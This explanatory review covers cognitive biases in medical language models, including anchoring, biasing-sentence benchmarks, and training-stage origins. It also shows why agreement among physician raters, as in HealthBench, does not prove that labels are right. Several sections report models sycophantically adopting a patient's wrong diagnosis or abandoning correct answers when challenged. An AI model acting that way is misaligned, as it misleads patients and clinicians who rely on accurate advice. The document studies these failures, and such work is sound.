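If models learn clinicians' reasoning errors from expert feedback, they should make similar errors. Researchers have tested many language models for anchoring, availability bias and related errors, and most models make at least some of them. But a model could also learn such errors from medical text or from being trained to agree with its users, and researchers usually can't identify the source by testing the finished model.

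### How the tests work

Researchers usually test for these errors by asking a model the same question twice, once as written and once with an added sentence that points to a wrong answer. For the breathless patient, the sentence might be "You recently saw a similar patient, who had worsening heart failure." They repeat this with many questions and compare the model's accuracy on the two versions.

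A fall in accuracy does not prove that an added sentence steered a model toward the answer it suggests, because any added sentence might distract the model. Some researchers therefore also count how many of the wrong answers match the suggested one. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 four-option questions wrong without the added sentences and 35 wrong with them. If the sentences only distracted it, about five of the 15 extra errors should match the suggestion, since each question has three wrong options. If all 15 match, the sentences almost certainly steered it.

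### Exam questions with a biasing sentence

In *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models*, Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024) used this design to build BiasMedQA from 1,273 US medical licensing questions. They wrote seven kinds of biasing sentence. To imitate availability bias, they mentioned a recent similar patient whom the model had supposedly diagnosed with the wrong answer. In other kinds, they told the model that it had previously been confident in the wrong answer, or cited the opinion of the patient or of colleagues. *HALF* (2025) repeated the test on newer models, including OpenAI's o4-mini.

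| Model | Results published | Accuracy without the sentence | Average fall with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2024 | 73% | 5 points |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2024 | 52% | 8 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 2024 | 50% | 18 points |
| PMC Llama 13B, a medical model | 2024 | 33% | 10 points |
| o4-mini | 2025 | 92% | 2 points |

Llama 2 70B's accuracy fell the most on average in the 2024 study, by about 20 points. PMC Llama's accuracy fell less, but it started close to the 20 to 25 per cent expected from random guessing.

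The averages combine sentences with very different effects. GPT-4 lost 14 points when told that most colleagues favoured the wrong answer, but only 0.2 points when told that it had earlier been confident in that answer. In 2025, DeepSeek V3 lost 25 points when told that the wrong diagnosis was the one doctors most often gave. Norman's Bayesian objection to the human experiments applies to some of these results, since a diagnosis that most doctors give is more likely to be right. The objection is less convincing for the sentence about a recent patient, where GPT-4 still lost about 5 points.

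Exam questions may also understate the problem, because models have often seen similar questions in training. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 415 clinical scenarios, and an AI agent chose a biasing sentence for each scenario. The model versions dated from August 2024 to June 2025 and included o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, the sentence changed the model's answer in 81.1 per cent of scenarios.

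That figure is not an error rate, because many of the scenarios had no single correct answer and a changed answer was not necessarily worse. The agent also picked whichever sentence seemed most likely to change the model's first answer. Pan, Jian and colleagues suggest that models have learned to ignore such sentences in familiar exam questions. Their evidence for this is mixed, because they describe the sentences as ineffective on exam questions in one place and highly effective in another.

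### Patients who insist on a diagnosis

In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026), the suggestion came from a simulated patient who believed in a wrong diagnosis and emphasised the symptoms that fitted it, but did not leave out the others. After three rounds of conversation, the model chose one of four answers. Accuracy fell from 64.0 per cent without the patient's mistaken belief to 25.0 per cent with it for GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 82.3 to 73.8 per cent for GPT-4o, and from 72.8 to 65.8 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The study appeared in June 2026 but tested much older models.

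Between 46.7 and 81.0 per cent of the wrong answers matched the patient's belief, depending on the model. Zuo and colleagues compare this with the one-third that random errors would produce, but that benchmark is too low because they deliberately had the patient believe the most plausible wrong answer, which a model would tend to choose more often anyway. A better benchmark would be how often models chose that answer when the patient had no such belief, but the researchers classified those answers only as right or wrong.

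In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues tested newer models in October 2026. Each model read the whole case and ranked its five leading diagnoses. The simulated patient then repeated a belief for three turns without mentioning any new symptom. When the belief was a wrong diagnosis close to the correct one, nine models adopted it in 32.1 per cent of conversations on average. The rate was 10.7 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna, the free-tier models of two widely used chat assistants. On cases from licensing exams, the accuracy of each of these two models fell by about 12 percentage points. The researchers had turned off extended reasoning, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length before answering.

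These errors come more from sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, than from anchoring, which would have made the models keep their first diagnosis. When patients expressed only mild doubt, without suggesting an alternative, models changed their leading diagnosis in 65.0 per cent of conversations on average.

### Early information in the case

Changing the order of the facts is a better test of anchoring because it gives the model no new evidence. Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, describes a test in which Jonathan Wang and Donald Redelmeier had GPT-4 answer as 500 imaginary clinicians. Every answer listed pulmonary embolism as a possible diagnosis when the case began with the patient coughing up blood, but only 26 per cent did when it began with the patient's history of chronic lung disease.

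This result closely resembles that of the triage-note study, and the Bayesian objection cannot explain it. However, it comes from one case and one old model. The 500 imaginary clinicians were all GPT-4, so they are not 500 independent observations.

In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on emergency triage in September. The models read progressively more of a conversation between a nurse and a patient and rated the patient's urgency from 1 to 5. The first four turns covered the patient's main complaint, and reading beyond them did not significantly improve the ratings. Deleting some of the later turns made almost no difference, but deleting the first four changed the ratings throughout.

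Clinicians did much better than the models on the same task. The models and three clinicians rated 50 simulated conversations and could choose when to stop reading and give a rating. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the correct ratings and 0 is chance, each clinician scored at least 0.887. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, scored 0.295, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 0.280 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.215. The clinicians tended to wait for later turns before deciding.

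In one check, Srirag and colleagues moved the main complaint to the end of the conversation, and the models' scores returned to their usual level once the models had received it. The models therefore seem to have relied on the complaint wherever it appeared, not only when it came first. This differs slightly from anchoring, which is what Srirag and colleagues call the error, but either way the models made too little use of the other evidence.

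A smaller study, *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* (2026), found no effect of anchoring. It added an anchoring suggestion to 50 cases, and the system's accuracy stayed at 50 per cent. But with so few cases, the study could easily have missed a fall of ten percentage points.

### Classifying errors after the fact

Researchers can also collect a model's wrong answers and try to identify what caused them, as Graber and colleagues did with clinicians' diagnoses. In *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes*, Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 193 questions from a British postgraduate exam between December 2025 and February 2026. They asked each question three times in a fast mode and three times in a slower reasoning mode. Of the 1,158 answers, 46 were wrong. Two reviewers attributed 11 of these to availability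 bias, three to premature closure and one to anchoring. The largest group was 12 answers that contradicted or misread the question.

The questions contained no sentences added to bias the model, so these figures do not measure how easily GPT-5.2 can be misled. The reviewers also knew that the answers were wrong, so hindsight is a problem here too. Their definition of availability bias included diagnoses that the training data probably over-represent, but they had no access to that data.

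Exam questions with fixed options may give a model few chances to anchor. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) describes a longer case in which a model kept to a diagnosis of infection through three rounds and never identified the patient's relapsed blood disease. An evaluator classified this as anchoring.

### Where the errors could come from

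A model that reads "known heart failure" and overlooks a clot may have learned the association from clinicians' writing, before any feedback training. Raters may instead have rewarded answers that left out the clot, or training to agree with users may have taught the model to accept whatever a prompt suggests. The model may also be treating the phrase as evidence, as a careful reader might.

Treating the prompt as evidence cannot explain all the errors. Manoranjan and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B accepted a fictitious disease in half of the conversations where the patient claimed to have it. Zuo and colleagues found that when a different model, o1-mini, made the final diagnosis from the same biased consultations, accuracy rose by about 10 to 39 points for most systems. The consultations therefore contained enough information for better answers, although o1-mini may also have been better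 at diagnosis in general.

Models do not simply reproduce clinicians' errors. In the triage study, the models neglected later evidence that the clinicians used well. In Wang and Redelmeier's tests, GPT-4 was more sensitive than physicians to whether a case described surgery in terms of survival or death. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no such effect, and some of its biases ran in the opposite direction to people's. Clinicians could still be a source of the models' errors, because training could exaggerate or distort what a model learns from them.

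Medical training can make a model harder to mislead. MedGemma 27B and Gemma 3 27B are built on the same base model, but MedGemma has had medical training. When a patient insisted on a plausible but wrong diagnosis, MedGemma changed its leading diagnosis in 48.3 per cent of conversations, compared with 79.2 per cent for Gemma. This comparison covers all of MedGemma's medical training, so it does not isolate the effect of clinicians' feedback.

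### Separating pretraining from later training

Developers first pretrain a language model and then fine-tune it, often starting with example instructions and answers. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested which stage mattered more for cognitive biases. They fine-tuned two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own examples and on the other's, with three training runs for each combination.

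They then measured 32 biases, mostly in everyday and business decisions. To test for anchoring, for instance, they asked a model how much of something to allocate, with or without first asking whether it would allocate more than 74 per cent. Models that shared pretraining had more similar scores than models that shared examples, the opposite of what would be expected if the examples caused the biases. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

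Fine-tuning still had large effects. One score, on a scale from −1 to 1, measured how much a conclusion's believability influenced a model's judgment of an argument. The original fine-tuning moved this score from −0.03 to 0.50 in T5 and from 0.04 to −0.32 in OLMo. After the swap, most versions kept the direction associated with their base model, so pretraining seems to have strongly influenced which biases fine-tuning brought out. Grouping by pretraining was fairly loose, scoring 0.104 on a measure where 1 would mean completely distinct groups, while grouping by examples scored 0.028.

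Other studies suggest that later training can reduce biases or add new ones. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) cites one study in which biases found in earlier GPT models weakened or disappeared in ChatGPT, and another in which fine-tuning introduced biases that the base model lacked.

The swap experiment used example answers rather than preference labels. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, November 2026) examined preference training by testing three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, at successive stages of training. It used three tests of sycophancy, one of which checked whether models abandoned correct answers to mathematical and medical questions when challenged.

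Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. The model versions from just before that stage scored at least 92 per cent as high on sycophancy as the versions after it. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. On the test that included medical questions, all three models abandoned correct answers less often at the end of training than after pretraining. However, the pretrained versions' scores are less reliable because they often gave malformed answers.

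Preference labels may still have contributed. The preferred answers in the training data scored higher than the rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy. Many of the example answers also came from other language models that had gone through preference training themselves. The largest of the three models had 8 billion parameters, so larger models might behave differently.

Both experiments suggest that an error in the finished model may not come from the last stage of training. But neither used clinicians' feedback, and the one that tested for anchoring did not use medical cases.

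### An experiment on clinicians' feedback

A model that anchors may therefore have learned to do so without clinicians' feedback. Conversely, BiasMedQA could miss an error that a model did learn from clinicians. If feedback taught a model never to suggest a clot test for patients with heart failure, it would omit the test with or without a biasing sentence, so adding the sentence would not lower its accuracy.

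A controlled experiment could test whether raters pass an anchoring error on to a model. Researchers would randomly divide clinicians into two groups and ask both to compare the same pairs of answers to the same cases. One group would read "known heart failure" at the start of each case, and the other would read it at the end. If the order changed the clinicians' preferences, the two groups' labels would differ because of a measured reasoning error.

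The researchers would then train two copies of one model on the same cases and answer pairs, each with a different group's labels. They could train a third copy on the second group's labels after reversing as many at random as the two groups disagreed on. Comparing this copy with the one trained on the first group's labels would show whether a shared error does more harm than the same amount of random error. Training each copy several times would show how much the results varied by chance.

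The researchers would then test all the copies on new patients whose need for a clot test they had established independently. If the first copy missed more of the necessary tests than the second, it would have learned the clinicians' error from their labels. The researchers should also test the copies on other pairs of diseases, presenting the same facts in different orders. A copy that also gave too much weight to early facts in these cases would have learned a general habit of anchoring, rather than only learning to omit one test.

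Nobody appears to have published this experiment with clinicians' feedback. The MedCalc-Bench experiment came close, but the errors in its original labels did not come from clinicians. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) addresses the same problem in preference training generally. It argues that reward models learn raters' cognitive biases and pass them on, and proposes giving less weight to comparisons that a bias probably affected.

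A positive result would show that clinicians' feedback can teach a model to anchor, but not that it had done so in any particular product. To test a product, its developer would have to compare the model before and after training on clinicians' feedback, as Yang and colleagues did for sycophancy. Outsiders could do this only if the developer gave them access to both versions.

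## Why agreement among clinicians does not show that labels are right

A cheaper way to check labels than a controlled experiment is to ask several clinicians to judge the same answer and measure how often they agree. High agreement is good evidence that the clinicians make few random errors, but much weaker evidence that their labels are right, because clinicians who share an error also agree.

### Three measures of agreement

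Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which five obstetricians classify 20 traces of a baby's heart rate as normal or abnormal. Obstetricians A and C agree that six traces are abnormal and eleven are normal, and they differ on the other three, so their percentage agreement is 85 per cent (17 of 20).

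Two raters would sometimes agree by luck. A calls 30 per cent of the traces abnormal and C calls 45 per cent abnormal. If they gave verdicts at random in those proportions, they would still agree on 52 per cent of traces. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.69.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If nearly every trace were normal, chance agreement would be very high, and kappa could be close to 0 even with 85 per cent agreement. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, warn that this makes it hard to compare kappa values between studies.

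Researchers often measure agreement on scaled scores with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). The ICC is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers being rated, rather than from differences between raters or from measurement error. Raters who differ by half a point will have a high ICC if the answers range from terrible to excellent, and a low one if the answers are all about equally good.

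The ICC can therefore be higher where percentage agreement is lower. In *From risk classification to clinical action*, a 2026 test of chatbots' advice on preventing diabetic foot ulcers, two reviewers scored 100 outputs on two scales. They gave identical scores to 60 outputs on the first scale and 71 on the second, but the ICC was 0.66 for the first and 0.34 for the second.

Researchers can calculate all three measures without knowing the right answer. Geijer and colleagues distinguish reliability, the consistency of the ratings, from validity, which requires an external criterion. Among the hypothetical obstetricians, E calls 60 per cent of the traces abnormal, far more than most of the others. Pairs of obstetricians agree on 73 per cent of traces on average, and on 88 per cent if E is left out. A developer who wanted consistent labels might drop E. But if E recognised a danger sign that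 the others missed, dropping E would remove the only correct labels for some traces.

### How a shared error raises agreement

Suppose two pairs of raters decide which of 100 patients need a test for a blood clot, and 50 of the patients need it. In the first pair, each rater makes random errors on 10 per cent of patients. In the second pair, neither rater makes random errors, but both reject the test for the same 20 patients who need it, because those patients' notes begin with "known heart failure".

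| | Accuracy | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors only | 90% | 82% | 0.64 |
| Shared error only | 80% | 100% | 1.00 |

The less accurate pair agrees perfectly. Kappa does not reveal the problem, because it corrects only for the agreement expected if the raters' verdicts were unrelated.

A shared tendency can also lower agreement if it misleads only some raters. If two raters each have a probability *p* of being right about an item, and their remaining errors are independent, they agree with probability

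*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

This gives 58 per cent agreement when *p* is 70 per cent, and 52 per cent when a misleading phrase lowers *p* to 40 per cent. If the phrase is so misleading that *p* falls to 10 per cent, agreement rises to 82 per cent. Raters who are right 90 per cent of the time also agree 82 per cent of the time, so the agreement rate alone would not distinguish them from raters who are nearly always wrong.

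The same problem arises with scores. A rater's score can be written as

true quality of the answer + shared error + rater's own leaning + random error.

When a researcher subtracts one rater's score from another's for the same answer, the true quality and the shared error cancel out, so the difference is the same whether the shared error is zero or three points. Maria Shriver's *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an extract from a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, compares this to looking at a shooting target from behind, where an observer can see how scattered the bullet holes are but not how far they are from the bull's-eye.

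In *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia*, three reviewers rated chatbot answers about a childhood bleeding disorder. In six areas, including medical accuracy and safety, they agreed exactly 120 times out of 120, for an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 1.000. The paper advises caution because the scores varied little and clustered near the top of the scale. Reviewers who give almost every answer a top score will agree with one another whether the answers are excellent or the reviewers have all missed the same fault.

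### HealthBench's check of its grader

HealthBench uses the language model GPT-4.1 to grade answers. To check its grading, HealthBench's developers collected 60,896 judgments from 186 physicians. For each judgment, a physician read a conversation and a model's answer, then recorded whether the answer met a particular criterion. The judgments covered 29,511 combinations of conversation, answer and criterion. About 94 per cent of these combinations were each judged by exactly two physicians, so when the two disagreed there was no majority.

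The developers used macro-F1 to measure how closely the grader agreed with the physicians. The F1 score for one verdict is the number of times two raters agree on it, divided by the average number of times each gives it. In the obstetric example, A and C agree on six abnormal traces and call an average of 7.5 abnormal, so their F1 for "abnormal" is 0.80. Their F1 for "normal" is 0.88. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores, 0.84, so it gives both verdicts equal weight even if one is much more common.

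GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 against the physicians. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, repeated the check on 3,000 randomly sampled examples. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707, while the physicians scored 0.681 against one another. The grader therefore agrees with a physician about as well as another physician would. This is useful because no developer could pay physicians to grade every answer in every test. But the comparison doesn't show how often the grader or the physicians are right, because its only standard is physicians' opinions.

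Other researchers rely on the macro-F1 check when they use the GPT-4.1 grader. Agnoli and colleagues used the grader to score Google's AI Overviews on 41,180 criteria, partly because their own coders had no clinical expertise. The overviews earned 38.2 per cent of the available points. If physicians and GPT-4.1 tend to overlook the same kind of mistake, that score is wrong, and the macro-F1 check could not have revealed the error.

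### How accurate the grader could be

Kaul and Khurshid show that the agreement figures are poor evidence of accuracy. They examined the 5,105 HealthBench items on which GPT-4.1 and exactly two clinicians had judged whether an answer was free of factual errors.

| GPT-4.1's verdict | Both clinicians: no errors | Clinicians disagree | Both clinicians: errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 3,175 | 1,050 | 246 |
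| Errors | 221 | 208 | 205 |

GPT-4.1 and both clinicians gave the same verdict on 3,380 of the 5,105 items. If those verdicts were right and GPT-4.1 were wrong on every other item, its accuracy would be 66.2 per cent. Both clinicians would be right on the 467 items where they both opposed GPT-4.1, and one of them would be right on each of the 1,258 items where they disagreed with each other. In total, 8,952 of the clinicians' 10,210 labels would be correct, or 87.7 per cent (Kaul and Khurshid give 87.6).

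If GPT-4.1 is instead right about every item, its accuracy is 100 per cent and the clinicians' accuracy falls to 78.5 per cent. The table is the same in both cases. Neither extreme is likely, but we cannot rule out either from the agreement figures alone.

Even this wide range holds only if unanimous verdicts are right. Suppose instead that 500 of the 3,175 answers that everyone passed contained an error that everyone missed. The numbers in the table would stay the same, but in the scenario most favourable to GPT-4.1, its accuracy would fall from 100 to 90.2 per cent, and the clinicians' from 78.5 to 68.7 per cent.

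The table does show that GPT-4.1 was more lenient than the clinicians. Both clinicians found a factual error in 451 answers, and GPT-4.1 passed 246 of them, or 55 per cent. A grader that passed every answer would have matched 78.8 per cent of the clinicians' labels, slightly more than GPT-4.1's 78.5 per cent. But its macro-F1 on these items would be only 0.44, compared with about 0.62 for GPT-4.1 and about 0.63 for the clinicians against one another. Comparing raters can show that one is more lenient than another, but not that all of them are too lenient.

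Kaul and Khurshid accept that a majority of clinicians usually has a lower average error than a single clinician, but HealthBench has only two clinicians for most items, so there is little consensus to draw on.

### Sources of disagreement in HealthBench

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas used the same 60,896 judgments to study why physicians disagree. Physicians agreed on 77.5 per cent of items. They judged that answers met the criterion 77 per cent of the time, so two physicians giving verdicts at random in that proportion would agree on about 65 per cent of items. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is roughly 0.36.

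Borgohain and Mariathas then divided up the variation in the labels. The physician's identity explained 2.4 per cent of it, and the criterion explained 15.8 per cent, since answers meet some criteria more often than others. They attribute the remaining 81.8 per cent to disagreement that depends on the particular item and to each physician's own inconsistency. However, some answers really do meet a criterion while others do not, and their statistical model had no separate term for these differences, so they must account for part of the 81.8 per cent.

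With many items, kappa is close to an intraclass correlation (ICC), so roughly 36 per cent of the variation is common to physicians who judge the same item. The criterion accounts for about 16 percentage points of this, which leaves about 20 for other features of the item. This shared variation would include any error that all physicians make about a particular answer, and the statistics would not distinguish such an error from a real property of the answer.

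The small effect of physician identity means that most physicians were about equally strict, but it doesn't show that their labels were right. If every physician were too lenient by the same amount, physician identity would explain no more of the variation than it does now. Borgohain and Mariathas also removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns, and disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. This is good evidence that a few unusual graders did not cause the disagreement, but removing them cannot reveal errors that typical graders share.

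Missing information had a clearer effect, more than doubling the odds of disagreement. Physicians disagreed on 28.0 per cent of items from conversations that other physicians had marked as lacking context or ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2 per cent where there was no uncertainty.

Physicians did not disagree more when the only uncertainty was in medical knowledge itself (the disagreement rate for these items was 13.4 per cent). They may have correctly agreed that an answer should admit the uncertainty, but they may also have learned the same convention for handling questions that research has not settled.

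Borgohain and Mariathas suggest reporting models' results separately for items on which physicians agree and items on which they do not. This would stop a model from losing credit just for siding with one of two physicians who disagree. But developers should not treat the agreed answers as known to be correct, because they would include any error that all the raters share.

No physician judged the same item twice, so the data also cannot separate consistent differences in judgment from momentary lapses. Such lapses can be common. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with borderline changes and repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53 per cent of the time.

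### Psychiatrists who disagree about safety

Low agreement is also hard to interpret, because it can come from mistakes or from defensible differences of opinion. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, three psychiatrists scored 360 chatbot responses on eight qualities. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for a single psychiatrist's scores ranged from 0.09, for how clearly a response stated its limits, to 0.30, for active listening. Values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the range to 0.22–0.56.

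The psychiatrists disagreed more when the stakes were higher. Jafari and colleagues measured how far the three scores for a response typically lay from their average. The distance was 0.60 points for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for responses about ADHD. Scores for responses about hallucinations varied as much as scores for those about suicide, but the six responses the psychiatrists disagreed on most all concerned suicide or self-harm.

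Jafari and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different clinical philosophies. In interviews, one psychiatrist said they always asked first whether a response could hurt someone. Another cared most whether it would lead the user to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply would make people close the chat. The third stressed the user's culture and circumstances. The scores also differed in a consistent direction, with the most lenient psychiatrist scoring a response higher than the strictest in 52 per cent of comparisons and lower in only 15 per cent.

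This is convincing evidence that the disagreement was not all random, but it does not show that philosophy explains all of it. Some of the ICCs were probably low because the responses were similar. The psychiatrists' average scores for potential harm ranged from 3.9 to 4.8 on a five-point scale, where 5 meant no foreseeable harm. Vanbelle and colleagues explain that reliability falls when the rated items are alike, even if raters' errors are no larger. Similarity between responses could not explain the 1.7-point gap between two psychiatrists' average scores for how clearly responses stated their limits.

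The rubric's wording may have contributed to that gap. A score of 2 was for a response that had no disclaimer and strayed into diagnosis or treatment. A score of 4 required a clear statement of the chatbot's role and, where appropriate, a recommendation to see a professional. A response that recommended professional help but didn't identify the chatbot as an AI fits neither description well. The psychiatrists had to decide whether the recommendation or the missing disclosure mattered more, and their philosophies may have guided that choice. Clearer wording could have made their scores more alike even if their philosophies still differed.

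Jafari and colleagues also contradict their own rubric when they describe the strictest psychiatrist, who gave the highest average scores for potential harm (4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood). They take these scores as a sign that the psychiatrist saw more danger in the responses, consistent with a demanding outlook, but high scores on their rubric mean less danger. Their description may be wrong. If the psychiatrist misread the scale in the same way, part of the disagreement came from an ordinary mistake.

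A psychiatrist with a coherent philosophy can still be wrong about facts. Whether psychiatrists put safety or engagement first, they have to guess what a suicidal reader will do after reading the response. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that clinicians predict suicide risk only slightly better than chance. The psychiatrists may therefore have disagreed about suicide partly because their values differed and partly because some of their predictions were wrong. The messages were invented, so there were no real users to follow to check those predictions.

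*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) suggests that when physicians disagree, it is often about whether a consideration matters at all. Eight physicians labelled whether choices in 50 clinical cases promoted a value, violated it or were neutral towards it. Pairs of physicians agreed on 59 per cent of labels. In 83 per cent of the disagreements, one physician chose "neutral" and the other did not. In the remaining 17 per cent, one chose "promotes" and the other "violates". The labels do not show whether a physician who chose "neutral" had judged the value unimportant in that case or had not noticed how it applied.

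Adding more psychiatrists to Jafari and colleagues' study would improve the estimate of how common each outlook is without settling which responses help people. Jafari and colleagues doubt that discussion would settle this either, because psychiatrists might agree merely to conform.

### When physicians prefer a model's answers

In a comparison OpenAI published in June 2026, physicians rated replies from GPT-5.5 Instant above replies by other physicians. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says*, the model led in all five categories: accuracy, communication, completeness, following instructions and helping people make health decisions.

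The result is evidence that a model can learn to write better answers than the clinicians who provide its feedback. If different physicians forget different things when they write, a panel can correct many of their omissions.

Physicians who rate answers can catch an omission caused by forgetfulness, but they may penalise a model for avoiding an omission that nearly all of them consider correct. Suppose three in ten physicians forget to mention a clot when they write about the breathless patient, but everyone on the panel recognises its importance when reading. The panel will rightly give a higher rating to a model that mentions the clot. Now suppose nine in ten physicians believe known heart failure makes the test unnecessary. A model that correctly recommends the test will seem overcautious to them, and its rating may fall. The model could still win the overall comparison, since most conversations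 would not involve this error.

OpenAI's announcement gives no figures for agreement within the panel. It also does not make clear whether the panel knew which replies came from a model, or whether its members had given feedback during the model's development. Physicians with no connection to OpenAI would not have given such feedback, but they could still share errors common throughout the profession.

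Physicians' replies also score poorly against criteria written by physicians. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.4 running in ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0, while physician-written replies scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The physicians had unlimited time and web access. Some of the gap may reflect their unfamiliarity with writing chat-style replies. Still, physicians' rubrics evidently include things that other physicians leave out of their answers, so a developer could get different training signals from physicians depending on whether it asked them to write rubrics or replies.

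This matters more as models improve. Kaul and Khurshid argue that treating human opinion as the truth makes it hard to recognise when a model outperforms every human expert. If a model recommends a clot test that the whole panel considers unnecessary, the panel will rate the recommendation poorly whether the model or the panel is mistaken. A scan that found or ruled out a clot would be better evidence of which one was wrong.

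## Blinding, independent review and adjudication

Developers rarely have a scan to check a label against, so they usually try to improve labels by changing how clinicians produce them. Some hide information from raters, while others combine several judgments of the same answer or ask another clinician to settle disagreements. These methods work best when raters make different mistakes.

### Hiding the source and other raters' scores

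Knowing that a chatbot wrote an answer may make a rater judge it more harshly or more leniently. Hiding the source prevents this, unless the writing style gives it away. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) hid the source in *From Tool to Teammate*, where physicians scored diagnostic work by 70 other physicians and by an AI. But raters who don't know the source can still make errors that come from the case itself, such as overlooking a clot after reading "known heart failure".

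Reviewers sometimes make better decisions when they know the source of the first assessment. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed mammograms that a first reader, either a radiologist or an AI, had already marked. They were told which it was for a random half of the cases. The odds that their final decision was correct, judged by pathology or two years of follow-up, were 1.42 times as high when they knew (95 per cent confidence interval 1.14 to 1.78). They had read a summary of the AI's performance and common failures, so knowing the source may have helped them decide what to check.

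Hiding other raters' scores is instead meant to stop one rater's mistake from spreading. In the mammogram study, second readers always saw the first reader's marks. They missed the cancer in 32 of 52 readings when the first reader had missed it, but in only 13 of 316 when the first reader had found it. A second reading was therefore much less likely to find a cancer that the first reader had missed. The study can't show how much of this difference came from seeing the marks, because some cancers are harder to see than others and nobody read the images without the marks.

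A language model acting as second reviewer also needs blinding. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers, but the transcripts suggested that its analysis was not independent of them. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 21 configurations on 61 published hospital cases. When the models saw a clinician's list of diagnoses that left out the correct one, they included the correct one 5.4 percentage points less often on average. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while most configurations with large reasoning budgets showed no significant fall. A developer can avoid the problem by withholding the clinician's view until the model has answered.

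### Committing to a view before seeing the model's answer

In a commit-first design, the rater records a judgment of the case before seeing the model's answer. A rater who has written "15 per cent chance of a clot, should test" is less likely to be satisfied with an answer that mentions only heart failure. The design also gives the developer a record of what the rater thought, which a preference label does not provide. But the rater still reads the case before recording a judgment, so the design cannot prevent anchoring on the case's opening words.

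Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the design with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw an AI's suggestions along with the image, and eight recorded their own findings before seeing the suggestions. The first group reported 71 per cent of the findings that the AI had flagged, and the second reported 65 per cent. The difference was significant only at the lenient 10 per cent level that the researchers had chosen.

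Committing to a judgment first seemed to reduce agreement with the AI, whether or not the AI was right. The table shows the radiologists' accuracy on findings that experts seldom dispute.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI's suggestions at once | 96% | 62% |
| Committed first | 94% | 66% |

If the figures are taken at face value, committing first lowers accuracy by two points when the AI is right and raises it by four when the AI is wrong, so it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. The figures are too uncertain to use as a rule, but they explain why the design did not improve overall accuracy here, where the AI was right on 94 per cent of findings. Raters who judge an unfinished model may see many more errors.

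The radiologists who saw the suggestions immediately also agreed with one another more (kappa 0.55 versus 0.49), although the two groups were about equally accurate. A developer who chose between the designs by agreement alone would therefore pick the one in which the AI had more influence. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so time would not favor either design.

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians scored 85 per cent when they used the AI from the start, 82 per cent when they answered first and then consulted it, and 75 per cent without it. The difference between the two AI groups was not significant (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points), but on the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that used the AI from the start scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group using it, so physicians had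 more to gain from following it than from resisting it.

Committing to an answer before seeing advice does not stop people from abandoning a correct one. All 46 physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues answered before seeing the model's advice. The advice led them to correct 110 wrong answers and to replace 23 right ones. The study had no group that saw the advice before answering, so it cannot show how many more right answers the physicians would have given up without committing first.

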